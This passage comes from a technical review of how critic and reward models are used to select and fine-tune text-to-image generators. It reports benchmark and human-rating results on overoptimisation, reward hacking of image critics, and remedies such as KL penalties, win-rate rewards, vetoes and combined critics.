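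The team used AUROC to measure how well each critic separated good images from bad ones overall, and average precision over the five highest-scoring images to measure how well it did at the top of its ranking. This average precision is close to 1 when good images fill the top places. The results below are for 100 varied prompts and 150 prompts that asked for a specific number of objects.

| Critic | Varied, AUROC | Varied, top five | Counting, AUROC | Counting, top five |
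|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.595 | 0.622 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.570 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.657 | 0.611 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.877 |

A critic can agree better with human judgement overall and still be worse at picking the best samples. ImageReward beat PickScore overall on the varied prompts but did worse in the top five. On the counting prompts, it beat CLIP overall but did slightly worse in the top five. Some of these differences are small, but a developer choosing a critic for selection should look at how well each one does at the top of the ranking.

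TextNorm is the team's own correction. It compares the critic's score for the real prompt with its scores for similar prompts that mean something else. For "two dogs", the alternatives might be "three dogs" and "two cats". If r(x, y) is the critic's score for prompt x and image y, x₀ is the real prompt and x₁ to x_m are the alternatives, the new score is

e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σ_j e^(r(x_j, y)/τ)]

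where τ controls how sharply the formula responds to differences. In an invented example with τ = 1, image A scores 1.5 for "two dogs" and 1.6 for "three dogs", while image B scores 1.3 and 0.3. The original critic would pick A. TextNorm gives A 0.48 and B 0.73, because A's high score seems to have little to do with the number of dogs.

If a critic adds the same bonus for saturated colours, or the same penalty for a malformed hand, whatever the prompt, that amount appears in every term of TextNorm's formula and cancels out. TextNorm should therefore improve prompt faithfulness more than visual quality.

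The version in the table also combines ImageReward with PickScore, and on some prompts it subtracts a penalty when the two disagree. Combining them accounts for much of the improvement. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore's AUROC was 0.764. Comparing with alternative prompts raised it to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. When the alternatives were random prompts, AUROC fell to 0.641, so the choice of alternatives matters a great deal. The benchmark scores may slightly overstate TextNorm's performance, because the team tuned some of its settings on the same data.

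Kim and colleagues then used each critic to select from 16, 64 and 256 images for each of 90 prompts, and people judged the top four picks. TextNorm's picks were judged to match the prompt better than those of ImageReward and PickScore two to three times as often as they were judged to match it worse. Their visual quality was about the same or slightly worse, as expected from the formula.

People judged these images, so this is good evidence that a better critic selects better matches. It is weaker evidence about overoptimisation, because people compared different critics at the same N rather than the same critic at different N. The team shows examples of BLIP-2's picks getting worse as N rises, and of CLIP's picks becoming less realistic. These examples fit the theory, but they can't show how often quality falls or where it peaks.

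### What another critic's approval proves

Most later tests have a second critic score the winners, which is much cheaper than asking people, but the two critics may share errors. In the normal model, if the selecting critic's scores have a correlation c with the second critic's, best-of-N selection raises the second critic's score by c × m(N), whether or not quality improves. If two critics had a correlation of 0.5 only because both give higher scores to saturated colours, best-of-8 selection with one would raise the other's score by 0.71 standard deviations, and people might see no improvement.

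Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues, reports a best-of-8 test in which seven vision-language judges each chose among eight images for every prompt. Each judge ran a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a test of prompt faithfulness, rose from 73% to 79%. Both scores came from GenAI-Bench's own automatic metric, which limits what the test can show.

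A knockout depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because the best of the eight images must win three rounds. At GPT-5's accuracy of 66.8% on pairs from the same generator, the best image would win the knockout only about 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The true figure is probably higher, because the best image is easier to recognise than the better image in an average pair. Even when the best image loses, the winner can still be a good one.

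Judges with higher accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 also produced higher scores in the best-of-8 tests, with a correlation above 0.8. The benchmark measures accuracy against human labels, so this suggests that judges that better match human preferences select better images. But the tests included only seven judges, and the stronger ones may also agree more with the automatic metric for reasons unrelated to image quality.

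A larger experiment shows how much the verdict depends on the critic. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, treated selection as a search for good starting noise. For each of 200 prompts, they used about as much computation as FLUX.1-dev needs to generate 96 images and kept the image that a critic scored highest. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the chosen images from 0 to 100 on criteria such as accuracy, originality and visual quality.

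| Critic used to select | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images with a critic raised that critic's own score the most, which is not evidence of better quality. The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore each slightly lowered the other's score, since the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt into account and CLIPScore mostly doesn't measure beauty. The team calls this kind of overfitting "verifier hacking". The harm was small, probably because selection can return only images that the generator would make anyway.

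The combined critic ranks the images separately by each of the three scores and keeps the one with the best average rank. This makes it less likely to choose an image with a flaw that only one critic fails to penalize. The method got the highest grade from Gemini, the only judge in the table not used to select the images. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether people would notice the difference between grades of 84 and 88.

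Combining critics doesn't always help. On a test of colours, shapes, object counts and spatial relations, ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six categories. The aesthetic predictor probably made the combination worse, since selecting by that predictor alone lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58. But part of ImageReward's success may come from the test, which scores colours, shapes and textures with a version of BLIP. ImageReward is also built on BLIP, so the two may well make similar mistakes.

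The team also tested local searches, which take smaller steps and so were expected to be less likely to find images that the critic mistakenly scores highly. One method started from a random noise pattern, tried a few similar patterns, moved to the best one and repeated. These searches usually raised the critic's score a little less than random selection did. Gemini's grade was also lower than with random selection in every case, so these results give no evidence that local search was safer.

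Selection can also reduce variety, which scores for single images can't measure. When the team selected ImageNet pictures with a classifier, the chosen images for each category became more alike as the search grew. Every pick may look fine, but a user who asks for ten pictures of a dog might get ten typical dogs in similar poses.

*Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* by Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) describes a faster critic, which uses the generator's internal features instead of the finished picture. It cut the time for generating and checking images by 63.3% compared with a standard vision-language judge, so a developer could examine about eight images instead of three in the same time. If the two critics were equally accurate, this would raise the expected gain by about two thirds. The reported improvement was 2.7% on GenEval, an automatic test that underestimates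 good generators, so it isn't clear how much improvement people would see.

### Changing the noise instead of choosing

Picking the best of many samples discards most of the images generated. A more direct approach is to optimise the starting noise for the critic's score, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did in their bias experiments. The final image may then be one that the generator would be unlikely to make from random noise.

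*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method, also called MIRA, with an existing one, direct noise optimisation (DNO), on 45 prompts for animals. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the LAION aesthetic predictor. GPT-4o compared the results with ordinary images from the same generator.

| Method | Average aesthetic score | Wins against ordinary images, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
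| Ordinary generation | 5.37 | – |
| Best of 30 | 6.04 | 51% |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% |

The scores for selection fit a normal distribution well. With a standard deviation of 0.33, choosing the best of 30 images raises the score by 2.04 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 50 raises it by 2.25. DNO's average score is about 11 standard deviations above that of ordinary images. If the normal distribution held that far out, finding such an image by random sampling would take more than 10²⁷ attempts. The predictor could learn very little about images like these from its training data, so its high scores for them carry almost no information.

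With only 45 prompts, GPT-4o's win rates are too uncertain to show that any of these methods is better or worse than ordinary generation. The judge was also instructed to mark down excessive colour, sharpening and unnatural lighting, which are typical faults of DNO's images.

In a study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, even though the critic gave DNO's images an average score of 9.04 and MIRA's only 5.65. This is direct evidence that pushing a critic's score far enough can make images look worse to people, even when the generator hasn't changed.

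MIRA was designed to keep the image close to what the generator would normally produce. DNO restricts the noise instead, but similar noise patterns can lead to very different pictures. If each of 50 denoising steps enlarged a difference by 10%, for example, the final difference would be 117 times the original one. MIRA therefore minimises

−r + β × D

where r is the critic's score, D estimates how far the optimised noise has moved the generator's output distribution from where it started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact distance is too hard to calculate, so the team estimates it from the size of the corrections that the generator makes during denoising. A small β lets the image exploit the critic, while a large one leaves it almost unchanged.

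It isn't clear that MIRA beats simply picking the best of many samples. No human raters compared it with best-of-N or with ordinary images. With equal computing time, GPT-4o picked MIRA over best-of-50 only 53% of the time, or on about 24 of the 45 prompts. With HPSv2 as the critic, MIRA's lead over other noise methods was also smaller on newer generators, where people preferred it to DNO 55.8% of the time on SDXL and to ReNO 63.4% of the time on SDXL-Turbo.

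Images that a critic scores far too high can still help expose its weaknesses. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests searching for them and adding them to the critic's training data. People would have to label them, but a few hundred might reveal more than thousands of ordinary pairs.

### Selecting more cautiously

The simplest safeguard is to keep N small, which also gives up some of the possible gain. Jinnai and colleagues instead change the rule for choosing. Their method picks the sample y with the highest value of

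R(y) + β × (average similarity of y to all N samples)

where R is the critic's score. Suppose that an odd image scores 3.0 and has an average similarity of 0.5, while a more typical one scores 2.6 and has a similarity of 0.8. With β = 2, the totals are 4.0 and 4.2, so the typical image wins. This should filter out rare flaws that fool the critic, but also images that are unusual because they are unusually good. It wouldn't help with a flaw that most of the samples share. In the team's experiments with language models, the method beat ordinary best-of-N in a wide range of settings, with another critic as the judge. Whether it works for images is an open question.

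*EPIC* replaces the single score with a fixed list of requirements drawn from the prompt, such as "four blue bowls", and uses vision tools to check each one. It stops at the first image that passes every check. If an image fails, it edits the part that is wrong or generates a new image.

On GenEval 2, a single image from FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 34.2%. Having a vision-language model choose the best of 32 images raised this to 41.6%, while EPIC reached 71.5% with an average of only 13.6 runs of the generator or editor. Knowing what is wrong with an image seems far more useful than knowing only that another image scored higher. However, a model calculated these scores by checking requirements much like the ones EPIC works through.

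More attempts also give EPIC's checks more chances to accept a bad image. In an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, 91.7% of the requirements that the checks passed were actually met, but the checks passed only 61.8% of the requirements that were met. Most of their errors are therefore wrong rejections, which waste attempts, but a wrong acceptance can end the search with a faulty image.

On another set of prompts, the 200 in DrawBench, EPIC raised VQAScore from 0.856 for a single image to 0.896, but people did not confirm the improvement. Raters who didn't know which method had made each image compared EPIC with four alternatives, including single images and best-of-32. Counting each tie as half a win, they preferred EPIC's images 46.7% to 54.1% of the time for prompt match and 46.9% to 52.0% for visual quality. None of the differences was statistically significant.

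The study could have missed a small improvement, and people might notice a larger one on GenEval 2, where prompts contain up to ten requirements. But on DrawBench, VQAScore rose clearly while people had no clear preference, so a developer who had looked only at the score would have concluded that all the extra computation was worth it.

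## What happens when a generator is trained to please the critic?

Unlike picking the best of many samples, training changes the generator's weights, so that it produces high-scoring images more often. Users then get a better image on the first attempt, as long as the critic gives better images higher scores. If it doesn't, hundreds of small updates can turn a slight error in the critic into a flaw that recurs in the generator's images.

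### Two ways to train on a score

Most critics are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. The gradient route carries this calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights θ, and adjusts them to raise the score:

θ_new = θ + η ∇_θ r(G_θ(ε, p), p)

G_θ(ε, p) is the image that the generator makes from noise ε and prompt p, r is the critic's score, and η sets the step size. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a similar gradient in their bias experiments but changed only the starting noise of single images, whereas training changes the generator's weights, which affects the images for every prompt. Computing the gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so some methods compute it through only the last one or two.

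Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it also works with critics that provide no usable gradient, such as a checklist of yes/no questions. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), works as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the critic scores each of them.
2. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the image's advantage.
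3. An update makes the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage more likely, and those behind images with a negative advantage less likely.

If four images score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update favours the fourth image as a whole, with no information about which pixels raised its score.

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues compared the two routes using ImageReward as the critic. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on about 1.5 million user prompts, then had people compare images for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. The original generator's average ImageReward score was 0.170.

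| Method | Use of the critic | ImageReward score | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Gradient | 1.290 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Gradient | 0.818 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | Gives the original generator's better images more weight | 0.438 | 2 |
| The team's method | Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 1 |

ReFL had by far the highest score, but people preferred three methods with lower scores. ReFL's images were often overloaded with detail and fine noise. The team suspects that training through the critic's gradient is more prone to reward hacking because the gradient points directly to whatever pixel changes raise the score, including ones that mean nothing to people. ReFL alone is weak evidence for this, since it also pushed the score much further than the other methods. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because its score was close to that of reinforcement learning, and people still ranked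 it lower. However, the team ran its own version of DRaFT, and its reinforcement learning method had an extra safeguard of also training the generator on ordinary captioned images.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also describes reinforcement learning as less prone to overoptimisation, but notes that it needs more samples. For developers who use the gradient route, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes flattening the reward, so that it changes less when the image or the generator's weights change slightly. This should remove some of the reward for meaningless pixel changes, but no amount of flattening will remove a broad preference, such as one for saturated colours.

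### Images that sampling would almost never find

Each training update makes somewhat higher-scoring images common, and the next update starts from those. If each of 100 updates raised the average score by 0.1 of the original standard deviation, the final average would be 10 standard deviations above the original. That is nearly as far as DNO pushed single images, and much further than best-of-N selection can go.

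The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original generator and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p(x) is the original chance of producing image x, the best possible result under this penalty makes each image's new chance proportional to

p(x) e^(r(x)/β)

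Suppose 1% of the original images have a flaw that earns 3 points from the critic, while all other images earn 0. The trained generator would produce the flaw in 17% of its images with β = 1, and in 80% with β = 0.5. A strong penalty limits how often the flaw appears, but it would limit a rare and excellent kind of image just as much, because it restricts how far the generator moves whether or not the change is an improvement.

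Early stopping, which ends training before quality declines, has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers widely use both remedies, but there was little statistical evidence of how well they work.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, tested a third option. DRaFT leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA, so a developer can partly undo the training by shrinking the added weights afterwards. Generators trained on HPSv2 kept better PickScores with this method than with early stopping or a KL penalty. The test used a second critic rather than human raters. However, shrinking the weights takes little compute and no retraining, so a developer could show raters images made at several strengths and choose among them.

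Training can also reduce the variety of a generator's images, because the average score is highest when the generator always produces the single top-scoring image for a prompt. In the DRaFT experiments with the LAION aesthetic predictor, the images became nearly identical even with dropout of up to 95% in part of the critic. Adding a reward for LPIPS distance between images restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

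The DRaFT paper treats such failures as a sign of deficient critics. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues instead that they follow from maximising the average score without restriction, whatever the critic. This is clearly right about the loss of variety, because even a perfect rater of single images would give no credit for variety. But malformed or garish images require errors in the critic, since a perfect rater would at least steer the generator towards one good image.

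### Four runs on one generator

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, an open model that builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They repeated the training with four different rewards, for about 3,000 steps each, and tracked several other critics' scores during training. The results below are for the version with 1 billion parameters.

| Reward used in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
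|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic predictor | Object detection, prompt match | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | Its own | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes around a central object |
| ORM (judge of prompt match) | Its own | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes around a central object |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear pattern | Still saturated and unrealistic |

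In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any of the four runs.

The bare scenes make sense because the detector scores how clearly it can find the requested objects, and background clutter can only make them harder to find. Saturated colours are similarly an easy way to raise the HPS score. Malformed objects appeared with every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The critics had not reliably penalised such defects in the team's diagnostic pairs, so training did little to discourage them.

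The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, is a separate critic for malformed images. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". To word the question, the team started with a simple version and about 200 labelled images. In each round, they used a language model to examine the mistakes made with the current wording and generate new wordings, then kept those that worked best. The final wording mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

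GPT-4o then graded the trained generators on WISE, a test of whether images reflect knowledge of the world.

| Reward | 1B model, realism | 1B model, aesthetics | 7B model, realism | 7B model, aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
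| All three | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case and lowered aesthetics somewhat, probably because the images were less colourful. The grades only partly fit the account of reward hacking. Training the smaller model on HPS alone improved both grades, even though the resulting images had visible defects. Only the larger model, which started out more realistic, became less realistic. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that a flawed critic still helps overall. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have missed many of the defects. No human raters compared the trained generators, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

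### When do several critics protect each other?

Combining critics should help when they make different mistakes. If HPS overrates saturated colours but a detector doesn't, an image gains less from extra saturation under the combined score than under HPS alone. Combining doesn't protect against an error that both critics share, such as failing to penalise an extra limb. It also keeps some of each critic's bias, which is why Hong and colleagues' combined run still produced saturated images.

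A second critic is most useful when it measures something the first one ignores. In experiments comparing ReFL with reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues found that training on ImageReward alone made the skin tones of generated people less varied, raising their measure of imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659. They then trained one generator on ImageReward, an object detector and a reward for varied skin tones. Imbalance fell to 0.499, and the ImageReward score was 0.701, compared with 0.783 with ImageReward alone.

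Simply adding scores together can still go wrong. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that different prompts have different highest achievable scores. A plain icon might reach at most 0.6 on some critic, and a landscape 0.9. Ordinary training keeps pushing the icon's score up even after the image is as good as it can be, when the score can rise only through the critic's errors.

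Their method therefore sets a separate target for each prompt. The original generator makes 50 images, and the team keeps the scores of those that no other image beats on every critic. Training moves the generator's other images towards those scores. GPT-4o also checks regularly for early signs of collapse. If it finds that one critic is causing them, the procedure drops that critic and returns to an earlier version of the generator. When only the more reliable critics remain, the targets can rise as the generator improves.

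Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo as the generator. They preferred the new method's images to the original generator's 76.3% of the time, and to those from a generator trained on a weighted sum of four critics 79.6% of the time. They preferred the new method at least as often over the weighted sum as over the original generator, which suggests that training on the weighted sum had not improved the generator.

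The choice of reliable critics is less convincing. Ba and colleagues kept ICT and HP, two critics they had built themselves, because these were the most accurate on a test that included their own Pick-High data. That data comes from their earlier work, in which they assumed that images from more detailed prompts were better. The human votes support the procedure as a whole, but they don't show that accuracy on this test is a good way to choose critics for training.

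### Do win rates prevent reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning can magnify a critic's errors even before the generator has changed much. In GRPO, scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The differences in the first set may be pure noise, but they affect the generator just as strongly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for much reward hacking.

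The Pref-GRPO paper trained FLUX.1-dev with two critics that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated and quality collapsed after about 160 steps. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The paper's own method, Pref-GRPO, instead has a judge compare every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images that it beats.

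Win rates don't remove the problem of scale. Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, so four nearly identical images with win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would have the same advantages as in the example above. Win rates do limit the reward for an extreme score. Suppose that seven of eight images have almost the same score and the eighth scores far higher by exploiting an error. Its advantage is about 2.6 with ordinary scores but only 1.5 with win rates, because beating seven images by a large margin counts the same as beating them narrowly.

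To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, the team also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images but helped much less with prompt faithfulness, which Gemini 2.5 Pro measured on the team's own test.

| Reward | Faithfulness | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 22.88 |
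| Win rates from those scores | 64.3 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares pairs | 69.5 | 23.02 |

Most of the gain in faithfulness thus came from the better judge, while the win rates mainly made training more stable. Scoring took moderately longer, at 7 seconds per step instead of 3 with eight images per group. But Wang and colleagues compared the trained generators using only automatic scores and example images, so they have not shown how much better people would find the results. If the judge that compares pairs is also biased toward dark images, win rates will still reward them.

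### The Arena experiments

The most detailed evidence about training comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, an October 2026 study by the team behind Arena. The team tested its rewards one part at a time, then entered the trained generators in live voting. The main experiments used FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters.

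At every training step, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 in total. Over 150 steps, that comes to 172,800 images. For each one, the reward determined how far to move the generator's prediction. FLUX.2-dev predicts a velocity v, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image. With the team's settings, the training loss for one image is smallest when

v_new = v_old + a (v_image − v_old)

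where v_image is the velocity that would lead to that image, and a is the image's advantage divided by 5 and limited to between −1 and 1. An image with an advantage of 1 therefore pulls the prediction a fifth of the way towards itself, and one with an advantage of −1 pushes it equally far away. The team calculates the advantage from the average for the prompt but the standard deviation of the whole batch. If all 24 images for a prompt score nearly the same, their advantages stay small, which avoids the problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

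Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the quality of each trained version's images against the original generator's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. It compared every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as half a win if its verdict changed with the order. The team tested five checkpoints from each run and reported the best one, so the win rates below are somewhat inflated. GPT-5.4 also judged the same checkpoints.

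| Reward | Wins according to Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wins according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's preference model alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus constraint checks | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

When Arena's preference model was the only reward, the score it gave kept rising throughout training, but the judged quality soon stalled and then fell. Even the best checkpoint was no better than the original generator according to Gemini, and was clearly worse according to GPT-5.4. Using PickScore as the reward did no better with Gemini as the judge, reaching a best win rate of 46.1%. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Training included a small KL penalty, which evidently did not prevent the decline.

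The trained generator failed mostly at following the prompt. In the run with Arena's model, its images stayed at least as good aesthetically as the original generator's, but they were less faithful to the prompt and kept getting worse in this respect. A preference model combines all qualities into one number, so a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object. Here the generator added generic decoration and left out things specified in the prompt.

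The faithfulness checklist alone did even worse, washing out detail and dropping requested styles. Combining the two rewards made up for some of each one's weaknesses, but the generator began adding objects that made the checklist easier to satisfy. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

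The constraint checks penalise such additions. The checks helped most when the team applied them only to prompts that left little room for invention. When the team applied them to every prompt, they also removed harmless background detail, and the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%.

Adding critics is not enough by itself. The team also trained a generator with an existing recipe that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore and, in some stages, rewards based on GenEval and rendered text. It won only 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4.

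### Vetoes and averaged weights

The team next examined 205 failures of the generator trained with constraint checks. The two recurring exploits were unrequested garbled text and photographic realism in images that should have looked like drawings. A vision-language judge can detect the garbled text from one image. It detects the drift towards photographs by comparing the new image with one from the original generator, because a single image doesn't show whether the style has shifted.

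If the judge finds an exploit, a veto removes any positive reward from the preference model:

z_safe = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score in standard deviations from the batch average, and v is 1 if the image contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. An image with garbled text gets 0 if its z is 2, but keeps its score if its z is −1. An image without an exploit gets no bonus. Adding a bonus for passing the exploit checks lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6%. With a bonus, the generator can raise its reward by exploiting the detectors as well as the preference critic.

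The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, but they changed where the generator failed. The version without vetoes clearly lost to the original generator on 204 prompts and the version with vetoes on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. The team then averaged the changes that the two runs had made to the weights:

Δ_final = ½ Δ_without + ½ Δ_with

Averaging models trained with different rewards gave the best result, 66.0%. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave 64.4%, so the different rewards seem to matter, but a difference this small could be chance. The evidence is stronger with PickScore as the preference model, where averaging raised the win rate from 58.1% to 62.6%. Each setup was trained only once, so the margins of error don't include variation between runs.

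The recipe also worked on a second generator, Ideogram-4. Training damaged its ability to render text, so the team added a reward for spelling requested words correctly. Arena's preference model gave a win rate of 26.6% without the faithfulness and constraint checks and 55.3% with them. The team saw no clear exploits, so the vetoes were unnecessary.

### More votes for the critic

A preference model trained on more votes also produced a better generator. The team repeated the generator training that included faithfulness and constraint checks, using versions of Arena's preference model from different points in that model's training.

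| Votes seen by the preference model | Wins according to Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| All, over 5 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 percentage points, and the last added about 3. But these gains depended on the checks. With the checks, a preference model trained on only 10,000 votes gave a slightly better result than the full model did without them. So a developer with a small budget should probably build the checks before collecting millions of votes.

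### Do people agree with the judges?

The training rewards and the judges could share errors. Qwen3.6-27B was the backbone of the preference model and also answered the checklists and detected exploits. Gemini models wrote the checklists, and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the best checkpoints. Live votes on Arena are a much more independent test.

The final trained version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202.1 on Arena, about 69 points above the original's 1132.8. This implies that it would win about 60% of votes against the original. Each score has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, so anything from 57% to 62% is plausible. The table compares the win rates implied by live votes with those from the judges.

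| Trained generator | Live votes | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev with constraint checks | 58% | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| FLUX.2-dev, final version | 60% | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Ideogram-4 with constraint checks | 53% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

The study's most important result is that people preferred the trained versions, but neither judge is consistently reliable about the size of an improvement. Gemini's 66.0% corresponds to a gain of 115 Elo points, far more than the live gain, and GPT-5.4's 57.2% corresponds to 50 points. GPT-5.4 was closer for FLUX.2-dev but greatly overestimated Ideogram-4's improvement, rating it as the larger of the two when live votes implied the opposite.

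Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Arena voters mostly compared the trained generator with other generators, so its win rate against the original is inferred from the Bradley–Terry model. Voters typed their own prompts, while the judges' prompts came from a set filtered to remove very short and non-English requests. Only the judges followed written criteria.

Choosing checkpoints by Gemini's judgements on the same 1,000 prompts probably inflated its win rates too. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that were not used for training or selection, Gemini preferred the final FLUX.2-dev only 60.1% of the time. This is close to the live result, although the team attributes the lower figure to simpler prompts.

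### When the critic gives written feedback

A score doesn't show what is wrong with an image, so some developers have the critic rewrite the prompt instead. If an image for "four brown monkeys" contains only three, the critic, a vision-language model, writes a more explicit prompt. Training then moves the generator's predictions for the original prompt towards those for the new one. The generator can still pick up the critic's tendencies, even though training doesn't maximise a score.

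Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, found that their critic added unrequested scenery or lighting to 59% to 74% of its rewrites. In the monkey example, it mentioned a mossy log and golden sunset light. To measure the effect, they told a critic to include a sunset in every rewrite. The share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images that contained a sunset then rose from 2.2% to more than 80%, with little or no improvement in prompt faithfulness.

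Their remedy uses two versions of the rewritten prompt that differ only in the mistake. One describes four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset, and the other describes three. Subtracting the generator's predictions for the two prompts cancels most of the shared scenery:

target = v(original prompt) + λ w [v(four monkeys, sunset) − v(three monkeys, sunset)]

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and w gives it more weight at noisy stages, when the layout of the image takes shape. With this method, sunsets stayed below 4% of images. Under the team's ordinary critic, the GenEval 2 score rose by about 11 points for two generators and by 1.9 for a third. Those scores come from another vision-language judge, but errors in the judge are unlikely to explain such a large drop in unwanted sunsets.

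### Labelling what the generator makes now

New human labels are the most direct remedy when a critic has to score images unlike any it was trained on. Even a few can help a lot, because the Bradley–Terry loss has its largest gradients on pairs that the critic gets badly wrong. Votes on images that exploit the critic should therefore correct it much faster than the same number of votes on ordinary images.

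The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Hong and colleagues built a useful critic from about 200 labelled images, and the Arena team found two exploits by examining 205 failures. But the Arena team turned its findings into vetoes and did not retrain the preference model on new votes about the trained generator. It is unclear how many rounds of training and relabelling it would take before new exploits stopped appearing, or whether they ever would. The labels would also have to come from images made late in training, since the errors that matter at that stage may be almost absent from images made in the first few hundred steps.
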